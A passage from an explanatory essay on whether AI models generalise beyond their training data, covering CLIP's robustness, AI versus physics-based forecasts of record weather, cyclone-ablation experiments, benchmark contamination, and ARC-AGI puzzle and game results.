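OpenAI also fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labels using CLIP's internal representations. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the changed tests. Some of what a model learns from ImageNet's labels evidently applies only to ImageNet.

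### Why CLIP did better

CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in several ways, including the amount and source of its training data, its use of language and its training objective. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately. They found the original Flickr captions for over 460,000 ImageNet pictures and trained a model on the pictures and captions together, as OpenAI had done with CLIP. This model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models. But an ordinary classifier trained without language on varied web pictures was about as robust as a CLIP-style model trained on the same pictures. Fang's team concluded that the variety of the training data explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

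More varied training data does not always make a model more robust. Thao Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP-style models on six collections of web pictures and found that each collection helped with different tests. Models trained on a mix of collections were often less robust than a model trained on the best single one.

A varied collection might also contain close copies of the test pictures. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether such copies explained CLIP's accuracy. They removed the pictures most similar to the test pictures from a web collection, until the rest were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures are. A CLIP model trained on the rest did worse on some tests, but its overall accuracy remained high, so close copies were not the main reason for it.

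In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan's team sorted web pictures by style instead and trained CLIP models only on natural photographs. These models did much worse on sketches and other renditions than models that had also trained on such pictures. Much of CLIP's skill with sketches came from other sketches, though it didn't need a near-copy of a particular sketch of a tractor to recognize it. That skill is largely the benefit of wider coverage described earlier.

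### Shapes, hospitals and genes

Many networks recognize sketches poorly because they rely on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pictures that combined one object's outline with another's surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, the figure was 22%. Ordinary photographs of cats show both the animal's shape and its fur, so a network trained on them could learn to use either one.

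Geirhos's team then repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same type of network trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. In 2023 Google reported 87% for a model with 22 billion weights, trained on about 4 billion pictures without this repainting. Scale can thus move a network closer to human preferences, though Google's model differed from ResNet-50 in architecture as well as in size and data. The test measures only which cue a model prefers when shape and texture conflict, so a model that prefers texture may still be able to recognise shapes.

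Networks can pick up similar shortcuts in medicine and biology. In WILDS, a 2021 collection of tests by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, a network learned to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. It was right 93% of the time on patches held back from its training slides and 70% on slides from another hospital, which differed in staining and other ways. The network had evidently relied partly on details of the training slides or of how those hospitals made them, whereas a doctor would treat a slide from another hospital as only a new source.

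In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested whether models trained on gene activity in large numbers of cells could predict what happens when researchers activate two genes in a new combination. Despite the large and relevant training set, none of the models did better than simply adding together the effects of activating each gene alone.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

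Weather forecasting lets researchers compare explicit programming directly with learning. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a programmed model called HRES. People wrote its equations, which describe how air moves, warms, cools and carries moisture. A computer divides the atmosphere into cells, uses the equations to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. The equations apply in the same way to temperatures above and below the record high.

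GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks that forecast the weather without physical equations. Their developers trained them to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. To forecast further ahead, the networks use their own output as the next input. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with an older version of its physical model, so the data already reflected the physics in that model.

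Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested physics-based and AI models on record heat, cold and wind. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce many heat records at neighbouring places.

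Across all 2020 weather, the networks generally had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length, with its largest advantage in short forecasts. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A network with such a cap would resemble the learner that stored examples of *x*² for *x* up to 10 and answered 100 for every larger *x*.

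When the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Zhang works, announced the study, his co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events (KIT, 2026). By October, several groups had challenged the comparison behind this conclusion, and Zhang himself had co-written a paper on its limits.

### What choosing the record days does to a forecast

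The main objection is that Zhang's team chose the test cases by their outcome. Suppose that, given the best available information, five temperatures are equally likely on a certain kind of summer day: 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C. The old record is 41 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 40 °C, every time. The table compares this forecast with a constant forecast of 43 °C and a random pick from the five temperatures. Typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

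| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Typical error, record days | Average miss, record days | Average miss, days above 43 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 °C | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3 too low | 4 too low |
| Always 43 °C | 4.1 | 1.0 | none | 1 too low |
| One of the five at random | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3 too low | 4 too low |

The first forecast is the best over all days, and on average it is neither too high nor too low. On record days, when the temperature reaches 42 or 44 °C, it is 3 degrees too low on average. On days above 43 °C, it is 4 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the size of the record even though the forecast has no upper limit. The second forecast predicts a record every day, which is wrong three days in five, but it looks by far the best on record days.

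Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that, for any fixed set of information, even a perfect forecast of the average is too low on outcomes chosen for being above a threshold, and that raising the threshold can't make the shortfall smaller. They add that real charts mix many places and situations, so the shortfall may not grow smoothly. Still, the growing shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found does not alone establish a cap.

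HRES computes one possible course of the weather, so it is more like the random pick than the average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that testing forecasts only on observed records favours such a forecast because it doesn't shrink towards the average. But in the example, the random pick is also 3 degrees too low on record days, and its typical error is larger than the average's, so the example doesn't support this as a complete explanation. Choosing record days explains why the networks' forecasts were too mild, but something else has to explain why HRES did better. HRES may have had better information about those days, it may have predicted extremes too often, or the data used to score it may have favoured it.

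### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that HRES did predict some extremes too often. They compared it with the networks Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the records of 2022. The table shows the results for heat.

| Model | Share of heat records missed | Share of its record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
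|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored the models only on days when a record occurred, HRES usually came first, as in Zhang's study. On a score that also counted false alarms, all three networks beat HRES in longer forecasts. That score can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which would make it a poor choice for a city that has to warn people about a heatwave. The researchers found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less, and that the rankings depended mainly on how readily each model predicted a record.

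This agrees fairly well with *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities in the same way before scoring them. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including for record-breaking weather. But the conversion uses the same data as the test, so the result shows how informative the forecasts could be, not how well a forecaster could have used them at the time.

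Over-prediction can't explain all of HRES's lead, though. For cold and wind, HRES predicted about as many records as occurred and still had the smallest errors on record days.

### Two versions of the truth

Nobody measures the weather at every point on Earth, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. A record that appears in one is often missing from the other. According to Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

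In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the networks against ERA5 and scored HRES against ECMWF's analysis, as is usual. Van Velthoven's team repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives typical errors in two-day forecasts for the records in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, scored by ERA5 | Heat, scored by ECMWF's analysis | Wind, scored by ERA5 | Wind, scored by ECMWF's analysis |
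|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, whether HRES or the networks are more accurate depends on the reference data. The networks' errors hardly change, but the error of HRES is more than twice as large when measured against ERA5 as against ECMWF's analysis. The ranking also changed with the reference when the researchers selected cases where both HRES and a network had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Zhang and colleagues had also selected cases by forecast and found HRES more accurate, but they scored that test against ECMWF's analysis.

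For wind, HRES was more accurate than the networks when measured against either reference. The networks were more accurate against ERA5 in the cases where both they and HRES had forecast a wind record, so the result depends on how researchers select the cases. But the wind result is the best remaining evidence that these three networks were worse at forecasting the strength of some extremes.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

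Newer networks produce an ensemble of dozens of different forecasts for the same day instead of a single average. The share of forecasts above the old record serves as the probability of a new one. ECMWF runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, so both methods produce probabilities. Researchers can score these on every day, including those without a record, by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 for none. For a 30% chance of a record, the penalty is 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't.

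Wessel's team compared forecasts of the 2022 heat from ECMWF's ensemble and two networks of this kind from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the ensemble on record heat, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

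These figures rely on ECMWF's analysis, which Google had also used to train the two networks. When scored against ERA5 instead, the networks did not consistently beat the ensemble. Wessel and colleagues therefore used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither network had trained on directly. On records, WeatherNext 2 was still 10% to 19% better than the ensemble, and WeatherGen was 7% to 16% better. Both networks missed more records than before: about half of the station records were hotter than all of a network's forecasts. ECMWF's ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

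Part of the networks' advantage came from a fault in the physical ensemble, whose forecasts were too close together and often too cool. Forecasting centres routinely correct such faults statistically. When Wessel's team did this, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of records that exceeded every forecast in the ensemble fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the networks. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its overall score for records was only 14% better than the uncorrected one's. The networks still led, but by less than the count of missed records suggests.

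Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic networks, including WeatherNext 2, to see how far beyond the old record they remained useful. They measured that distance in local standard deviations, based on how much a month's extreme varies from year to year. In two-day forecasts scored against ERA5, the networks beat ECMWF's ensemble by 18% to 34% at the old heat record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. If the networks had a hard limit at the record, one might expect their advantage to shrink beyond it.

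But the larger figure is weak evidence about very extreme heat. Only 28 cases in the whole year were that extreme, and neighbouring cases may have belonged to the same heatwave. The probabilities ECMWF's ensemble gave for such heat were also about eight times too high, so the networks improved on it mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Some of the ensemble's false alarms could reflect differences between ECMWF's model and ERA5, the dataset used to define the records. In the 28 cases of such heat, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

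The results for cold are more convincing. There were 203 cases two standard deviations beyond the record, and all four networks forecast the ones that occurred better than the ensemble did. WeatherNext 2's error was roughly half the ensemble's. For wind, one network beat the ensemble at every distance beyond the record and every forecast length. Two others lost their lead in longer forecasts of the most extreme records, and a small network did worse than the ensemble throughout.

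### Taking the strongest cyclones out of the training data

Weather that breaks a local record may still fall within a network's training distribution. These networks train on data from the whole world, and a temperature that is new for London in July may be common in Madrid. Zhang's team note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

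Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by choosing the network's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an earlier weather network, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, then retrained it from scratch without the strongest tropical cyclones. They removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to storms of Category 3 to 5. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they also trained a version that kept all the strong storms but had a random quarter of the data removed. Other versions lacked strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific. They trained each version five times and tested them all on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose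 pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

The versions trained on strong storms from every region forecast the test storms fairly well, though they underestimated their strength somewhat. The version trained without any strong tropical storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When its forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It did as well as the others on storm tracks, weaker storms and ordinary weather, so the usual average scores did not reveal this failure.

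The comparison between these versions is much better evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the comparison with HRES. All versions had the same architecture and objective, and the researchers tested them on the same storms against the same reference, so the choice of extreme cases affected them all alike. The version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the one trained on all of it, which rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause.

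The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these examples didn't help the model forecast strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical storms get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising air. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm.

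Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. Versions trained without one region's strong storms still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong storms matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 storms. The network had therefore learned something about tropical cyclones that was not tied to a place, even though its input includes location. It could forecast strong storms in a region where it had trained on none, but not storms stronger than any in its training data.

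Even the fully trained version had not learned all the physics. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards, so wind speed and pressure have to match. In FourCastNet's forecasts, they did not match within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms.

### Where the dispute stands

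Physical models no longer consistently forecast record-breaking weather better than AI does. For heat, two independent teams found that networks that give probabilities did better than ECMWF's ensemble, and station readings support one team's finding. Newer networks also do well on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the paths of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did. But a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not unusual, so this is only weak evidence of how well FGN can forecast unprecedented strength. For wind, the results are mixed. The evidence on heat comes from a single year, 2022, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid.

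Researchers don't yet know whether the networks can extrapolate to weather unlike anything in their training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a limit on this ability. The October papers compared finished systems without removing any extremes from the training data. Sun's team did remove extremes, but only for one older network and one kind of storm. The team expects other networks to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but has not shown this. Physics World reported in June 2026 that Zhang's group was testing networks that give probabilities. Repeating the cyclone experiment with such a network would answer the question more directly.

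More computing power would not supply the missing storms, and reliable global records cover only a few decades. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on extreme events simulated by physical models, and report that FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts improve greatly when its training data includes such storms. Adding simulated events could make forecasts safer by exposing the networks to a wider range of weather, but what the networks learned about unrecorded weather would then come from equations that people wrote.

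## New tasks given to large models whose training data is secret

Sun's team could remove the strongest cyclones from FourCastNet's training data because they had all of it. Outside researchers can't do this with a leading language model, since they don't have its data and couldn't afford to retrain it. Instead, they have to test it with questions that its training data is unlikely to contain.

### Contamination

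Contamination can make a mediocre model look excellent. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues reworded the questions of several well-known tests and trained a model with 13 billion weights on the reworded versions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original tests. A search for matching wording did not find the reworded questions. Contamination can also happen without cheating, because people post test questions in forums and tutorials that developers later collect.

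Researchers can test a model whose training data is secret by altering known questions so that a memorized answer is wrong, or by using material that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 twenty easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten that were older than its cutoff and none of the ten recent ones. The test was small, but a gap that wide suggests that the old problems or their solutions were in the training data.

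Material released after a model's training cutoff can still resemble its training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's cutoff. The training data probably contained a lot about the first Slay the Spire. Recent questions also may not be new to the next model, because its training data may include them.

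Test makers can also keep their questions private. This prevents ordinary leaks, but outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes. Private questions can still reach a company, because anyone who tests its model through its servers has to send them there.

### Altered questions

In early tests with altered questions, language models did much better on the familiar version of a task. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

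In the same year Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models counterfactual tasks, familiar tasks with one convention changed. In base 9, for example, counting goes from 8 to 10, so 5 + 7 is written as 13. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much worse in base 9, although it usually answered simple questions about the new convention correctly. It still did better than guessing on most altered tasks, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers but less general than the procedure. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that a model has only memorised.

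GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match its style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's exact wording. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

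In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. The changes barely affected the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4o but lowered the scores of some smaller models by several points. Scores also varied among the 50 versions of the test, though much of that variation could be chance, since the score of a model that solves 90% of such problems will typically vary by about 3 points from one set of 100 to another.

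Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy far more. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked, the researchers mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. On problems of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points, and the reasoning model o1-preview's fell by 17.5.

These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models soon narrowed the gaps. When McCoy's team repeated the cipher test with o1-preview, the model decoded about 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Changing the numbers in a school problem no longer seriously tests such a model, though it may still make mistakes on questions that closely resemble famous ones.

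### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple researchers tried a different kind of change in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They made four puzzles gradually larger while keeping the rules the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

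The team compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, with versions that answered without long reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored about zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle did not help much.

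Critics soon objected that a model had to write out every move and that one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 8% of the time, even if it understands the puzzle perfectly. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the longest answers would exceed the token limit, and reported that models could write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. But that program is in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence of extrapolation.

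The token limit can't explain all the failures. The models were already failing at eight to ten disks, though the solution for 10 disks takes only about 10,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000.

Another puzzle, River Crossing, had a worse fault. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and certain combinations of people can't be left together. Apple's boat held three people in the larger versions, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs, so the researchers had counted it as a failure of reasoning when models didn't solve puzzles that had no solution. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, though, the models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

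One of Apple's findings holds despite these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five moves in a solvable River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee's team suggested that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web. If so, familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the length of its solution, but the team could not check this without the training data.

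### Puzzles meant to resist memorisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a test in 2019 with this problem in mind. Each task in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task the rule might be to keep only the largest shape, and in the next to extend a line until it hits a wall.

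Memorised answers should not help, because every task has its own rule and the tasks for official scoring are private. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one task. People take about five minutes on these. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests.

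| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview | nearly 80% | – |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about 16% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| Late 2025 | Competition winner | – | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

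The competition results come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the results for o3-preview, GPT-5 and Grok 4 from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the newest results from ARC Prize's *Results*. The rows are only roughly comparable. Competition entries had to run on little computing power and faced a more closely guarded set of tasks, while OpenAI's o3-preview was very expensive to run. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released did worse than the preview.

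The winning program of 2020 searched through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. The best entry of 2024 used test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on each new task's examples. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the next advance as a "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution to a task, gets feedback and improves it. The company Poetiq built such a loop around GPT-5.2, had it write and correct a program for each task, and reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The average human test-taker scores 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

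*ARC-AGI-3* argues that pretraining on more data with more compute hardly improved scores on ARC-AGI-1, and that even the base models of early 2026 did poorly on it. The large gains came with models that reason at run time. But the foundation also came to doubt its own scores, because a developer can have a model invent more puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, which might cover the possible rules so densely that few private tasks would be truly new. Dense coverage is also why the learner that stored examples of *x*² did well between 0 and 10.

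The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a line of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the usual colour codes in ARC tasks, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This shows that the model knew the format well, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private tasks or needed to.

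### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by releasing ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

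The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and tried to avoid similarities to existing games. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a program that solved both could be only half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play won more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations. The private ones are harder, and the designers used different mechanics in them so that training on the public games would help less.

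The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one, not that everyone can. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

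The score depends on how few actions a player uses. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle as the baseline. An AI's score for the level is

(baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 100%, one that needs 40 gets 25%, and one that needs 80 gets about 6%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the second-best of ten players originally set the baseline. The later change hardly affected the results.

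This scoring penalises blind trial and error, but it also makes progress look abrupt. A model that completes only the first of five levels, using twice as many actions as the baseline player, scores 1.7%. A model that completes two levels as efficiently as the baseline player scores 20%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported 1.5% for Opus 4.8. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra had two very different results, 62.7% and 99.9%.

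### Two harnesses, two scores

The same model produced both results, but the foundation ran it in two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's private reasoning carries over from one action to the next. The Adapter also has the record of a game summarised when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

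OpenAI had pushed for this change in July. Its researchers had noticed that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction turned on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder private games.

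ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
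| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Within each column, only the reasoning effort changes. Raising it from low to maximum increased the score by 45 points on the Standard harness but made almost no difference on the Adapter. A model that retains its earlier conclusions apparently needs less reasoning before each move.

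The bottom row is harder to explain. Without reasoning, Astra scored higher on the Standard harness than it did with low effort. On the Adapter, also without reasoning, it beat its best Standard score by 34 points. If the setting really turns private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to carry over, and most of the Adapter's benefit must have come from keeping a better record of the game.

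The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can learn anything a person can.) But the Adapter contains no information about the games. Chollet objects to a harness that someone made for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that are open to all of a company's customers. The foundation had seen a harness of the first kind, from Duke University, raise Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but leave it at 0% on another.

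People also remember their own thoughts between moves, so the Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with human players. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and it also tests how well a model selects what to write down. The foundation thinks a future AGI should pass with the Standard harness too.

By late November, several other models had reached or come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't specify a harness, but thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 97.7% as Fable's score with the provider's harness and 79% as its Standard score, a new high. Anthropic evidently had an equivalent of the Adapter, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* had described as inaccessible to rival developers.

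### What Astra's score is evidence of

There is strong evidence that Astra learned new rules during the games. With the Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. Astra could not have done this by trying buttons at random, and a memorised solution to another game would not have helped.

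Astra's notes also show it working with rules. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added the rules for combat and for moving guards as it encountered them, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This fits the "new rule" kind of novelty listed earlier, except that the model had to discover the rule itself.

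The comparison with people counts actions but not the thinking between them, and it leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, if the total covers each of the set's 55 games once. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed. The test is also limited to games in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and every level has a definite way to win. The foundation says that Astra's result is progress towards generalisation but does not make Astra AGI.

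The biggest uncertainty is how much the games differed from Astra's training data. The format had been public since a preview in the summer of 2025, so a developer could have built thousands of similar games and trained a model on them, as the foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles. If Astra was trained this way, it still solved games it had never seen, but it had already had a lot of practice at working out unfamiliar games of that kind.

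Some evidence suggests that Claude Opus 5 had such practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used, and it doesn't cover Astra.

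*ARC-AGI-3* argues more broadly that reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model has enough knowledge of it and something can check the answers exactly. It says human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field in this way. That contrast is too strong, since people also reason better about things they know. The foundation wrote this in April, when no model could play its games. If knowledge of similar games was necessary, either the models acquired it within five months or their general knowledge turned out to be enough. The scores can't show which, because the private games are new as far as outsiders know but can't be shown to be new to the models.

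### Whether one new test predicts another

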